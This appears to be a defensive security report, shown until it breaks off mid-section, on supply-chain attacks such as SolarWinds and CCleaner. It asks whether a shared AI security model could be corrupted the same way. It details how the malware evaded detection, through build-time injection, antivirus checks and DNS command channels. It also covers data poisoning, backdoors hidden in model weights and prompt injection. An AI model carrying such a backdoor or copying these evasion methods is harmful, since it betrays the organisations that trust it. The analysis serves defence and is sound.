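# Supply-chain compromise of security tools, and whether a shared defensive AI model would repeat it at larger scale

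## How security tools are built, updated and trusted

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims by corrupting a supplier's product or service. The victims usually let the attacker in by installing an update they have every reason to trust. Security tools such as antivirus programs and vulnerability scanners are well suited to this kind of attack because they run on a large share of an organisation's machines, need deep access to them and constantly download updates from their makers. Organisations now also use AI models for some of their security work. If many of them rely on the same model, an attacker who corrupted it might reach them all at once, as an attacker who corrupts a popular scanner can. Whether that comparison holds depends on how scanners and models each reach their users, and on who has to trust whom along the way.

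"Security tool" here includes administration software with similar privileges. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also groups antivirus software with IT-management and remote-access software, because they all commonly need elevated privileges. SolarWinds Orion, the best-known product compromised in a supply-chain attack, was used to monitor and manage networks. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists it as an IT management product.

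### One update, from the developer to the customer

Merrow Freight, an invented company, runs a vulnerability scanner on its 4,000 computers to look for known flaws in the other software on each machine. A developer at the vendor changes forty lines of the scanner's source code, the human-readable text of the program, so that it recognises a newly discovered flaw.

The developer sends the change to a repository, a store that keeps every version of the code, and a colleague reviews it. At this point the vendor is trusting its staff and its server. An attacker with a developer's password could add a few lines that the reviewer might miss, and an attacker who controls the repository server could skip the review. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, gives a real case of each: a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who redirected funds with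 a malicious change, and an intruder who put two malicious changes into the server that held the code of the programming language PHP. The vendor is also trusting strangers, because its scanner contains open-source libraries, pieces of ready-made code that other people publish for free, and each library goes through its own development process with the same weak points.

After review, the build system turns the source code into the program that customers install. Everyone who handles the program later assumes that it matches the reviewed source. But an attacker inside the build system can add code during each build without changing the repository, so another review of the source would find nothing. The SolarWinds attackers did this. SLSA therefore treats source integrity (the code is what the producer intended) and build integrity (the program comes from that code, unmodified) as separate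 properties.

The vendor then signs the program. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark that shows who released a file and that it has not changed since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes the process. The signer holds a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Often, an outside body called a certification authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the signer's name. Software on Merrow's computers uses the public key to check the mark.

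An attacker can steal the private key or trick a certificate authority into issuing a certificate in the vendor's name. Cooper and colleagues also list a threat that requires neither, in which the signer signs malicious code. If the attacker has already tampered with the build, the vendor will sign the result as usual. The signature will be valid, but it proves only where the file came from, not that it is harmless.

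The signed program now goes into the update channel, which consists of the servers, keys and client software a vendor uses to deliver new versions to customers. The *Overview* of TUF, a framework for securing such channels, breaks an update into three steps: the client learns that a new version exists, downloads it and applies it. An attacker who controls the servers but has no key cannot get a forged program past a client that checks signatures. They can still serve the same old file for months, so that Merrow never learns of the new version, or present an older, flawed version as the latest. TUF counters this with extra records containing version numbers, expiry dates and a fingerprint of each file. An attacker who also has the key can deliver their own program, and it will pass the signature check. According to TUF, whoever obtains a key that signs everything can compromise the clients,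 which is the reason to require signatures from several keys.

At Merrow, the scanner's client software checks the signature and installs the program with administrator rights. Nobody at Merrow reads the code, and with most commercial products nobody could, since the customer gets only the finished program. So Merrow is trusting the developer, the reviewer, the libraries, the build system, the key holder and the servers, based on one automated check that covers only the last part of the route. Merrow does decide how soon to install an update and what the scanner may do on its machines, but CISA observes that customers often accept the default settings and that products tend to ask for more privileges than they need.

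No arrangement removes this trust altogether. SLSA accepts this and recommends trusting a small number of shared platforms, hardening them manually and automatically checking everything they produce. This is sensible because one well-guarded build system is safer than ten badly guarded ones, but it also means that more customers depend on each remaining platform. Good practice, as well as carelessness, can therefore create a single point of compromise, which is one component whose corruption exposes every organisation that relies on it.

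### Pipelines, version tags and commit hashes

In practice, few of these steps involve a person. An automated process called a continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD) pipeline takes source code through stages such as build, test, package and deploy, according to NIST. The pipeline usually holds the passwords and keys it needs, such as those for publishing a release.

Customers have pipelines too. Merrow writes its own booking software, and its pipeline runs the scanner on every new version before release. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, developers build pipelines from "actions", ready-made steps that other people publish. Merrow uses an action from the scanner's vendor, so the scanner runs in the same pipeline that holds Merrow's cloud passwords. GitHub warns in its security guidance that a single compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on a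 repository.

Merrow's pipeline has to specify which version of the action to run, either by version tag or by commit hash. A version tag is a label, such as "v2.1", that the maintainers attach to one saved state of the code. The maintainers, or an attacker who gets into their repository, can later move the label to a different state, and a pipeline that uses the tag will then run that code instead. A commit hash is a long string of characters calculated from the saved state itself, so different code gives a different hash. To pass off other code under the same hash, an attacker would have to construct a second valid state that produces the identical string, which is a hard cryptographic problem. A pipeline that uses the hash therefore gets either the code Merrow chose or an error.

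Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an intruder redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the action for Trivy, the company's open-source vulnerability scanner, to malicious code. Pipelines that used those tags kept running with no visible sign of the change.

Using a fixed hash, which engineers call pinning, has drawbacks that partly explain why tags are still widely used. A pinned pipeline does not pick up fixes until someone changes the hash. GitHub also says that Dependabot, its tool for warning users about flawed components, does not create alerts for actions pinned by hash. And the hash covers only the action's own code. If that code downloads another program when it runs, as a scanner's action may well do, the hash does not protect against changes to the download.

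Tags can usually be moved, but GitHub (2025) announced "immutable" releases, whose tags nobody can change or delete once the maintainers have marked the release. This is why GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* calls a full hash the only way to fix a "non-immutable" action in place. Aqua Security says the "immutable" badge does not prevent anyone from moving a tag, since GitHub displayed it next to the poisoned tags. Aqua's own guess is that the attacker moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which would have locked the malicious code in. That explanation is compatible with GitHub's account.

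Aqua Security gives two explanations for why one tag escaped replacement. In one place it credits the immutable-release feature. In another it says the tag already pointed to the code on which the attacker based the forgeries, so replacing it made little sense. This case therefore does not settle whether immutability protected the tag. Immutability protects whatever a tag points to when it is marked immutable, whether that code is good or bad.

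### What counts as a supply-chain compromise, and what does not

MITRE defines software supply-chain compromise as manipulation of the source code, the update mechanism or the compiled release before the final consumer receives the product. Under CISA's narrower definition, the attacker breaks into the vendor's network and corrupts the software before the vendor sends it out. Both definitions are for software that customers install. The wording at the start of this section adds "or service" because many users of an AI model never install it.

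Three other problems that reach customers through a vendor are often called supply-chain compromise too. The first is exploitation of a flaw. Suppose someone finds a programming mistake in Merrow's scanner and uses it to break into machines where the scanner runs. The vendor shipped the code it meant to ship, and the attacker has to find and attack each customer separately. The second is theft of a vendor's data. If someone breaks into the vendor and copies Merrow's scan reports, Merrow's weaknesses are exposed, but the scanner on its machines is unaltered. Such a theft can still lead to a supply-chain compromise if the stolen data includes a signing key or a password to the build system. In the third, which CISA calls a trusted-relationship attack and also distinguishes from supply-chain compromise, an intruder enters through a connection that a less secure third party already has with the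 target.

A faulty update is the hardest of the three to tell apart from the outside. The vendor releases a harmful update by mistake, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024 when it crashed Windows computers around the world. The update travels through the same channel and runs with the same privileges as a malicious one would, but no attacker is waiting to use the access. Such an accident is good evidence of how far and how fast an update can spread, but it gives none about how many customers an attacker would go on to rob or spy on.

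Those last two quantities are called reach and follow-up. Reach is the number of customers that receive the corrupted product, and it depends partly on the exposure window, the time during which they can receive it. Follow-up is what the attacker does in a customer's systems after the corrupted product has run there. MITRE notes that attackers may distribute a corrupted product broadly and then pursue only specific victims. If Merrow's vendor has 10,000 customers, 6,000 might install the bad version before the vendor withdraws it, and the attacker might pursue fifty of them.

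### The parts of a defensive AI model

A defensive AI model is a general or specialised AI model that an organisation uses for security work. In 2026 defenders use such models to search code for flaws, draft fixes and pick out the alerts that a person should review. Some also let a model respond to an attack, for example by cutting an infected machine off from the network. The example company, Merrow Freight, has a language model read the alerts from its 4,000 computers and lets it isolate a machine that looks infected.

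The model is trained on vast quantities of text and code from the web and other sources. Its developer depends on the people who wrote that material, and knows nothing about most of them. An attacker can tamper with the model without breaking into anything, by publishing material designed to teach it behaviour the attacker wants in places where the developer is likely to collect it. This is called data poisoning. The closest equivalent in the scanner's history is the open-source library, which, unlike the training data, a reviewer can read.

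Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, much as a build turns source code into a finished program. The weights are stored in a file, which the developer can sign and an attacker can replace. They may also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the attacker can activate with a particular input, called the trigger. An engineer who suspects the scanner's build system can compile the source again on a clean machine and compare the results, or take the program apart and look for the extra code. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights in that way and say with confidence what the model will do. A valid signature does not show that weights are free of a backdoor, just as it does not show that a build is free of tampering, and the customer has fewer ways to check the weights.

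The provider runs the model on its own computers, and Merrow sends it requests over the internet without ever receiving the weights. Merrow has to trust that the model that answers is the one it chose, and that nobody at the provider has changed the standing instructions that accompany each request. An intruder in the provider's service could alter the model or the instructions, or read what Merrow sends. The name of a hosted model resembles a version tag in the previous chain, because the provider can put a different model behind it. Even when the provider promises a fixed version, Merrow has no file from which to calculate a hash, unlike a company that downloads published weights and runs them on its own machines.

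Merrow connects to the provider through a gateway, software that relays requests and answers between an organisation and one or more AI providers. Merrow uses it to keep its access keys in one place and to switch providers when one is down. An attacker who corrupts the gateway can copy the keys and change both requests and answers. The last part is the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions and carries out its actions. The model itself only produces text. If that text is "isolate machine 212", the harness sends the command, so the harness's permissions limit what a corrupted answer can do. The gateway and harness are ordinary programs that need updates, so everything about build systems, signatures and tags applies to them too.

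Researchers who study AI agents, meaning models that plan and act through tools, draw a similar distinction. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against such systems, places the security boundary around the whole workflow of data, tools and permissions. It lists datasets, model components, configuration files and dependencies among the things that can carry malicious content into that workflow. It classifies prompt injection separately from backdoors and supply-chain attacks. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a log entry on one of Merrow's computers. That is closer to exploiting a flaw than to a supply-chain attack, because the supplier delivered the model it meant to deliver.

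Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and claims as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. A claim this strong must depend heavily on how the layers are defined, but the practical point is easy to accept. Merrow can check the signature on every update to its harness and pin its gateway to a commit hash without learning anything about what went into the model's training data.

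## SolarWinds step by step

In 2020 attackers used updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product, to put a backdoor on the servers of thousands of customers. Several companies that investigated the attack later published analyses of the attackers' tools, so outsiders can follow it in unusual detail from SolarWinds' build server to customers' mailboxes. The biggest gap in the published account is how the attack began.

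### The months before the test run

Nobody has established how the attackers got in. In May 2021, after five months of investigation, SolarWinds named three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's software or device, large-scale password guessing, or a message that tricked an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. SolarWinds could not date the break-in, but its investigators found that the attackers had used stolen credentials and had lasting access to the development environment, internal systems and Microsoft 365 accounts for at least nine months before October 2019. They must therefore have broken in no later than January 2019.

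SolarWinds' first timeline, published in January 2021 in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, began in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity its forensic teams had found by then. After four more months of work, the company moved the start back by eight months, and the words "at least" in its later statement mean the start could be earlier still.

The attackers seem to have spent the time studying the company. According to SolarWinds, they read some employees' email and gathered files that probably contained source code for Orion and other products, though investigators could not recover the contents. Another file may have held data from the customer portal, including customers' names and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers. Such a list would help someone choose targets, but no investigator claims to know that the attackers used it that way.

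In October 2019 the attackers made a test run. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that they had put harmless code into an Orion build to check whether it would appear in the finished product. It did, and SolarWinds sent the altered version to customers, according to Krebs on Security (2021), a news site run by a security journalist. The real backdoor followed in February 2020.

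### SUNSPOT on the build server

To insert the backdoor, the attackers wrote a separate program and installed it on a SolarWinds build server. The security company CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate and named the program SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's report *SUNSPOT* describes how the program worked.

SUNSPOT started whenever the server started. Once a second, it checked the running programs for the Microsoft tool that controls the compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. When it found the tool, it read the tool's start-up instructions from memory to see which product was being built. If the product was Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that also contained the backdoor. The compiler then read the altered file along with the others. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup copy it had made.

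Much of the design served to keep the build from failing, because a failed build sends developers looking for the cause. Before the swap, SUNSPOT compared a hash of the original file with a stored value, which CrowdStrike thinks was meant to confirm that the replacement would fit. The replacement was stored encrypted, so SUNSPOT also checked its hash in case decryption had gone wrong. If either check failed, it left the build alone. The attackers also told the compiler to suppress warnings about their lines, since a warning would have appeared in the build log. They included a way to stop SUNSPOT after it finished any swap in progress, because a sudden stop could have left the source code half altered.

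The threat to other companies is less clear than SolarWinds suggested. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became its chief executive in January 2021, told the Senate hearing that SUNSPOT posed a grave risk to many software companies because they build their products in much the same way. Mandia also thought that an attack on the build process was more portable than one on the source code. The method probably does transfer, but the copy that CrowdStrike examined looked only for Orion and replaced only one file, and only while that file matched the stored hash. An ordinary edit to the file by a SolarWinds developer would have stopped the injection until the attackers updated their tool. To attack another vendor the same way, an attacker would first have to learn that vendor's build system, which seems to have taken months of access at SolarWinds.

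### Why review and signing did not help

SolarWinds found that the attackers never modified its source code repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the backdoor. The altered file existed only on the build server while a build was running. An engineer who checked the server's source files afterward would have found the original. Some accounts, including the one by Krebs on Security, say that the attackers put the backdoor into Orion's source code, but this is true only of the temporary copy that the compiler read.

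The signature was valid because SolarWinds signed the program after compiling it, when it already contained the backdoor. The affected component carries a SolarWinds signature from 24 March 2020. Cooper and colleagues had listed this kind of case, in which the signer signs malicious code, two years earlier.

The usual advice to install updates promptly and check that they are genuine therefore did not protect customers. Senator Marco Rubio called this the most insidious part of the operation at the hearing. An organisation that installed no Orion updates all spring was safer from this attack than one that installed them as soon as they were released.

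### SUNBURST at the customer

SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor that FireEye named SUNBURST. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (13 December 2020) traces the backdoor's behaviour on a customer's server. An administrator downloaded the update from SolarWinds' website and installed it, and Orion loaded the altered component as one of its own parts. The attackers had named their code after the Orion Improvement Program, a real SolarWinds feature, and disguised its network traffic as that feature's.

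SUNBURST did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. The exact delay was random, so defenders had no fixed interval to look for. A customer who tested the new version for a week before using it more widely would have seen Orion working normally.

After the delay, SUNBURST checked that it was running inside Orion and that the server belonged to a Windows domain, a type of managed network that organisations run. It then compared the programs, services and drivers on the machine with a built-in list of antivirus products and analysis tools. The list contained only hashes, so reading the code did not reveal the names, but FireEye recovered some of them by trying candidates until the hashes matched. If SUNBURST found a listed program or driver, it stopped and tried again later. This made it hard to catch by watching it, because it stayed silent while an analyst's tools were running. It disabled some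 listed security services by changing their settings, then waited before another attempt.

If everything on the list was absent or disabled, SUNBURST contacted the attackers through the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Almost every connected organisation allows DNS lookups, and whoever runs the servers for a domain can see the lookups for names within it. SUNBURST looked up a long, random-looking name within a domain that the attackers controlled. The name contained an identifier for the customer's server and an encoded form of the customer's network name. If the example company Merrow Freight had used Orion, the attackers would have learned from a single lookup that Merrow had installed the update, before they had sent anything to its network.

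The attackers could then control each copy through the DNS answer. An address within certain ranges made SUNBURST shut down permanently. An answer pointing to a second server made it open a web connection there, through which the attackers could send commands. FireEye concluded that the attackers probably selected their victims this way, using the encoded network names. At the Senate hearing, George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, also said they chose their victims from a wider group of vulnerable organisations.

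The web connection gave the attackers fairly ordinary capabilities, such as collecting information about the machine, copying files, running programs, disabling services and restarting the server. They hid commands in text that looked like harmless software data, and SUNBURST waited at least a minute between contacts.

### The second stage

In the networks that interested them, the attackers used the SUNBURST backdoor to bring in a customised version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies buy to test their own defences and that intruders also use. A loader, a small program whose only job is to start another one, put it into the computer's memory. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) reports that the attackers took particular care to keep the backdoor and the loader separate. A defender who caught Cobalt Strike would then probably have had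 little to lead them back to Orion.

Krebs on Security reported that by January 2021 investigators had found one of the loaders on the networks of the US departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and of the office that administers the federal courts.

Mandia could describe what came next because FireEye was one of the victims. The attackers first stole passwords and the digital tokens that prove a user's identity, so that they could log in as employees. Then they read the email and documents of particular people in the company's Microsoft 365 accounts, as though working from a list of information to collect. Third, they took source code from some companies, and from FireEye the tools its staff use to imitate attackers when testing a client's security. Kurtz added that the attackers could bypass multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as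 a code from a phone, by forging credentials that cloud services accepted.

The attackers disguised these intrusions as carefully as they had disguised the build. FireEye found that they gave their own servers names copied from machines in the victim's network, and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. They routinely removed backdoors once they could log in by legitimate means, and after that, removing Orion would not have locked them out.

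In June 2020 the attackers also removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment. Versions of Orion built afterwards were clean, but customers who had not updated to one of them still had the backdoor. According to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, customers could download affected versions from late March to early June, a period of about ten weeks. The backdoor remained secret for almost nine months. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) also records that the attackers were using accounts and reading data for several months before anyone saw signs of a breach.

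### How FireEye found it

SolarWinds had at least two chances to discover the backdoor earlier. It later found two customer support cases that it now believes may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The other case, in November 2020, did not lead to the backdoor's discovery either.

The alert that mattered came from FireEye's own network later that month. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told two House committees that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone goes on sale, so the alert would have been easy to dismiss, but FireEye's staff checked and learned that the employee had not registered the phone and someone else was using the account. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several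 Months' in FireEye's Network*, citing Mandia's Senate testimony, reports that the attackers had by then been in the network for "several months". Just before Thanksgiving, Mandia went to see the National Security Agency in person, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021).

More than a hundred FireEye employees worked on the investigation. They exhausted every other lead without learning how the intruder had entered, which left the machine with the earliest evidence of compromise, a SolarWinds server. Mandia called it the last place an investigator would look. The Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. FireEye's specialists translated the programs back into code that people can read, though with difficulty, and searched more than a million lines of it until they found the backdoor.

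FireEye announced its own breach on 8 December, told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published its findings the next day. SolarWinds says it provided fixes within about 72 hours of learning of the attack. FireEye also found a feature in SUNBURST that could stop the program from running, and activated it with help from Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers internet names. Mandia's statement doesn't describe the mechanism, but it may have been the DNS answer that shut the program down permanently, which would be consistent with GoDaddy's involvement. Shutting down SUNBURST did not stop intruders who already had other ways into a network.

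It is hard to judge how much the discovery depended on luck. Mark Warner, the senator who chaired the hearing, wondered whether the United States would still have been unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had not found it and chosen to report it. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, said the government had missed it because the attackers worked from inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies have little view of private networks, and because the government could not see enough of its own networks.

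Two facts about the discovery matter for the comparison with AI models. The alert came from the second stage, when the attackers used a stolen account, so a customer whose network they had never entered would have had no such alert. FireEye could then find the backdoor only because its specialists could take a compiled program apart and read it, which nobody can yet do with a model's weights.

### Naming the attacker

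At first FireEye identified the attackers only by a tracking number. In early January 2021 the US intelligence community said the hack was "likely Russian in origin", as Defense Daily reports, and Neuberger used almost the same words at the White House on 17 February. Six days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate hearing that his company had substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and had found none that pointed elsewhere. Kurtz said CrowdStrike could not corroborate a Russian origin but had no information to suggest that the attribution was wrong.

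On 15 April 2021, the White House formally attributed the compromise to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) in *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), which says that the intelligence community has high confidence in the attribution. Bing (2021), in *White House blames Russian spy agency SVR for SolarWinds hack*, reported for Reuters that no earlier formal statement had blamed a specific agency. The UK government made the same attribution that day, according to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence. The White House announcement accompanied sanctions that also covered election interference and the occupation of Crimea.

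The fact sheet gives the conclusion and the level of confidence but not the evidence, which is usual when the evidence comes from intelligence work. Smith's testimony offers some support from outside government, as does the finding of Mandiant, FireEye's successor company, which concluded in May 2022 that the attackers were APT29, a group it already tracked. The White House uses APT29 as another name for the SVR.

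### How many customers

Officials, companies and journalists have published very different figures for the size of the attack, largely because they were counting different things.

| Source and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 17 February 2021 | 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | Organisations known to be compromised |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 23 February 2021 | About 60 organisations | Second-stage victims that Microsoft identified from its cloud |
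| White House, 15 April 2021 | More than 16,000 computer systems | Systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted |
| Bing, 15 April 2021 | 9 federal agencies and hundreds of companies | Organisations compromised |
| SolarWinds, May 2021 | Up to 18,000 customers | Customers that downloaded an affected version |
| SolarWinds, May 2021 | Fewer than 100 customers | Customers hacked through SUNBURST |

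The figure of 18,000 comes from SolarWinds' download records, and the company complained that news reports had presented it as the number of customers hacked. It is an upper limit on the number that ran the backdoor, because some customers downloaded the update and never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact anyone. In this report's terms, 18,000 is therefore the upper limit of the reach. SolarWinds estimates that fewer than 100 customers saw any follow-up, or fewer than one in 180 of those that downloaded the update.

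SolarWinds reached the lower figure by estimating, from a sample of DNS data, how many customers' servers had communicated with the attackers' command server. DNS data is a sensible source because it would include the response that triggered SUNBURST's web connection. But an estimate from a sample doesn't identify every victim, and SolarWinds had good reason to prefer a small number.

SolarWinds called its estimate of "fewer than 100" consistent with the government's count of nine agencies and about 100 companies, which is slightly higher. The government was probably counting victims of the whole campaign. Warner told the hearing that investigators had found victims who did not use SolarWinds' products, and the April fact sheet describes a campaign that exploited Orion "and other information technology infrastructures". No official account shows how many of the roughly 100 companies the attackers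 entered through Orion. Microsoft's figure is lower because, as Smith explained, Microsoft could see the attack only once it reached a customer's use of its cloud services.

Neuberger warned in February that the count might rise, but the number of agencies did not, at least at first. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), held on 12 March, still refers to nine and says that most of them had completed an independent review to confirm that the attackers were gone. The GAO's review of January 2022 gives the same number but does not independently confirm it, because the GAO took the nine agencies from a National Security Council official and the "fewer than 100" from SolarWinds. The GAO also cautions that the attackers may still have undiscovered access to the networks of affected agencies and companies.

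The attackers never pursued thousands of the customers. The GAO found that their main purpose was espionage and that the customers they did pursue had high intelligence value. It adds that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. Neuberger had made a similar point in February, saying the scale of the compromise made it more than an isolated case of espionage because it could have become disruptive. Rubio shared her concern about what an attacker could do with such access, but told the hearing that everything found so far pointed to an intelligence operation.

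## From infected customers to intrusions

The gap between SolarWinds' 18,000 downloads and its estimate of fewer than 100 hacked customers has several causes, which the phrase "mass intrusion" runs together. Three quantities separate them: reach, the working share and the follow-up share. The working share is the fraction of the customers reached where the corrupted product runs and can do what the attacker built it to do, such as contact a server. The follow-up share is the fraction of working copies that the attacker then makes use of. Multiplied together, they give the number of intrusions:

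intrusions = reach × working share × follow-up share

For SolarWinds, the product of the two shares is less than 0.6%. We can't calculate each share separately because SolarWinds did not say how many customers never installed the update or had no internet access. If half of the 18,000 ran a working copy, the follow-up share was below 1.1%. If only a tenth did, it was below 5.6%, and the attackers passed over more than 94% of the networks open to them. The product stays small even with a higher victim count. SecurityWeek refers to early reports of more than 250 breached organisations, which would be about 1.4% of the downloads.

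### CCleaner: forty computers out of 2.27 million

The 2017 attack on CCleaner, a utility that removes unneeded files from Windows computers, is the only campaign with a count for every term. Attackers got into the build server of CCleaner's maker, Piriform, shortly before the security company Avast bought it. About 2.27 million computers received the corrupted version, which sent the attackers each computer's name and a list of its software. It could also download a second program onto computers the attackers chose.

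Investigators recovered the database from the attackers' server, complete except for a 40-hour gap. According to Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident*, 1,646,536 computers had contacted the server, which is about 73% of those infected. The attackers sent the second program to 40 of them, or roughly one in 41,000. Some of the 40 belonged to the same company, so fewer than 40 organisations received it.

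Even 40 may overstate the number of intrusions. Avast noted that delivering the program to a computer does not mean the attackers got into the company's network. Its follow-up, *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), found no sign of a further stage on any customer's machine. The attackers had put ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit, on four Piriform computers. Avast believes they intended it for customers too, but could not tell whether they meant to attack all 40 machines, a few or none.

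The published count changed several times before it settled. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* said the company believed the second stage had never activated, because it had seen no sign of it among the about 30% of CCleaner users who also ran Avast's security software. After the attackers' server was discovered, iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* reported an estimate of hundreds of machines. The complete database later showed that the number was 40.

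If the 40 had been scattered at random among CCleaner users, a 30% sample would almost certainly have included several. The first mistake therefore arose either because the analysis missed them or, more likely, because machines at large companies seldom ran Avast's product and so weren't in the sample. A sample of ordinary users is a poor way to count victims an attacker chose for being unusual. SolarWinds' figure of fewer than 100 is also based on a sample, in this case of DNS data, and could be too low for the same reason.

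The attackers chose which infected customers to target based on where they worked. iTnews reported that Cisco's researchers had found a list of 23 technology companies on the server, and named Intel, Samsung and Vodafone among the targets. Avast concluded from the server's logs that the attackers looked at which companies' computers were connecting and added suitable ones to the list. They also seem to have removed two companies after delivering the second program there.

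### ShadowHammer: targets chosen before release

SUNBURST's operators also chose their targets after seeing who had installed the backdoor, whereas the attackers who corrupted ASUS Live Update in 2018 chose theirs beforehand. ASUS installs this program on most of its computers to update drivers and other components. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that from June to November the attackers distributed corrupted versions, signed with valid ASUS certificates, from ASUS's own update servers. Each version contained a list of MAC addresses, the hardware identifiers of network adapters, and checked the computer's address against it. If it found a match, it downloaded the next stage. Otherwise it made no network contact, according to Business Today's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an account of Kaspersky's findings.

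In the formula, this check belongs to the follow-up share, because the corrupted program worked on every machine where it ran and the attackers chose to have it leave most of them alone. The working share covers only chance features of the customer's own set-up, such as a server with no internet access.

Estimates of the attack's reach vary widely. Kaspersky found that 57,000 of its users had the corrupted version and thought the total might exceed a million. In *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks*, Symantec counted at least 13,000 computers and put the possible total at half a million. CERT-EU, the response team for the EU institutions, gives about the same total in *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019). These totals are extrapolated from the customers of particular antivirus companies.

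Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples of the program. That is 0.06% to 0.12% of half a million to a million computers, but the number of targets may be higher or lower than the number of addresses. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* notes that at least one address belongs to a virtual adapter, and everyone who uses that adapter has the same address. Kaspersky may also have missed some samples, and therefore some addresses. On the other hand, some of the listed computers may never have installed the update. None of these analyses gives the number of machines that downloaded the next stage, and the server that supplied it was already offline when Symantec looked. The share of infected computers that downloaded it is therefore unknown, though it was almost certainly tiny.

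Choosing targets in advance kept the attack nearly silent, but the attackers had to know their targets' hardware addresses beforehand and could not exploit other interesting companies that happened to be infected. They did not always work this way. Kaspersky found similar code in the products of three other Asian companies, two of them game developers, where the backdoor had no address list. It collected information about each computer and could download more code.

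### NotPetya: a backdoor that could select, used on everyone

In 2017, 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the accounting program M.E.Doc, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. On 27 June that year, attackers used it to distribute NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. NotPetya's creators intended it to be destructive and had made recovery very unlikely even for victims who paid.

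The attackers had the means to be selective. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates from April, May and June. It collected the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the machine and sent the numbers to M.E.Doc's own update server, hidden in ordinary update checks. ESET observed that the attackers could therefore identify exactly which organisation was running each copy and choose their tactics accordingly. The backdoor could also steal files and email passwords, which would have made it useful for espionage.

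Neither analysis found any sign that the attackers chose among their victims on 27 June. The attackers used an administrator's stolen password to redirect the update server's traffic to their own machine for about three hours and twenty minutes. The backdoor checked for commands every two minutes by default, so a copy that ran throughout would have checked about a hundred times. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country. The only selection Cisco Talos identified was the choice of product, which limited the initial targets to Ukraine and organisations that did business there.

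For NotPetya, the formula gives only the number of starting points, because the malware then spread by itself through connected networks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital system, lost critical computer systems for about a week. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. The indictment accuses Russian military intelligence officers, and its charges remain accusations unless a court convicts them.

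Six weeks earlier, ransomware sent through the same backdoor had infected few machines. ESET's tentative explanation is that M.E.Doc released a clean update on 17 May, which the attackers had not expected, and most customers had installed it before the ransomware went out on the 18th. The attackers were willing to hit everyone, but far fewer customers still had a working backdoor. Customers who updated promptly were safer in that case, the reverse of what happened with Orion.

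### Kaseya: an unaltered product and a corrupted service

Kaseya's VSA is a program for managing computers remotely. Many of its users are managed service providers, companies that look after small businesses' computers. On 2 July 2021 the criminal group REvil used VSA to install ransomware on the computers of the providers' clients.

Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* describes an attack on servers that customers ran themselves. The attackers exploited flaws in VSA that had no fix yet, bypassed the login and used the product's normal functions to send out the ransomware. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had altered its code. Sophos' *Kaseya VSA supply chain ransomware attack* explains that a managed computer carries out any request from its VSA server.

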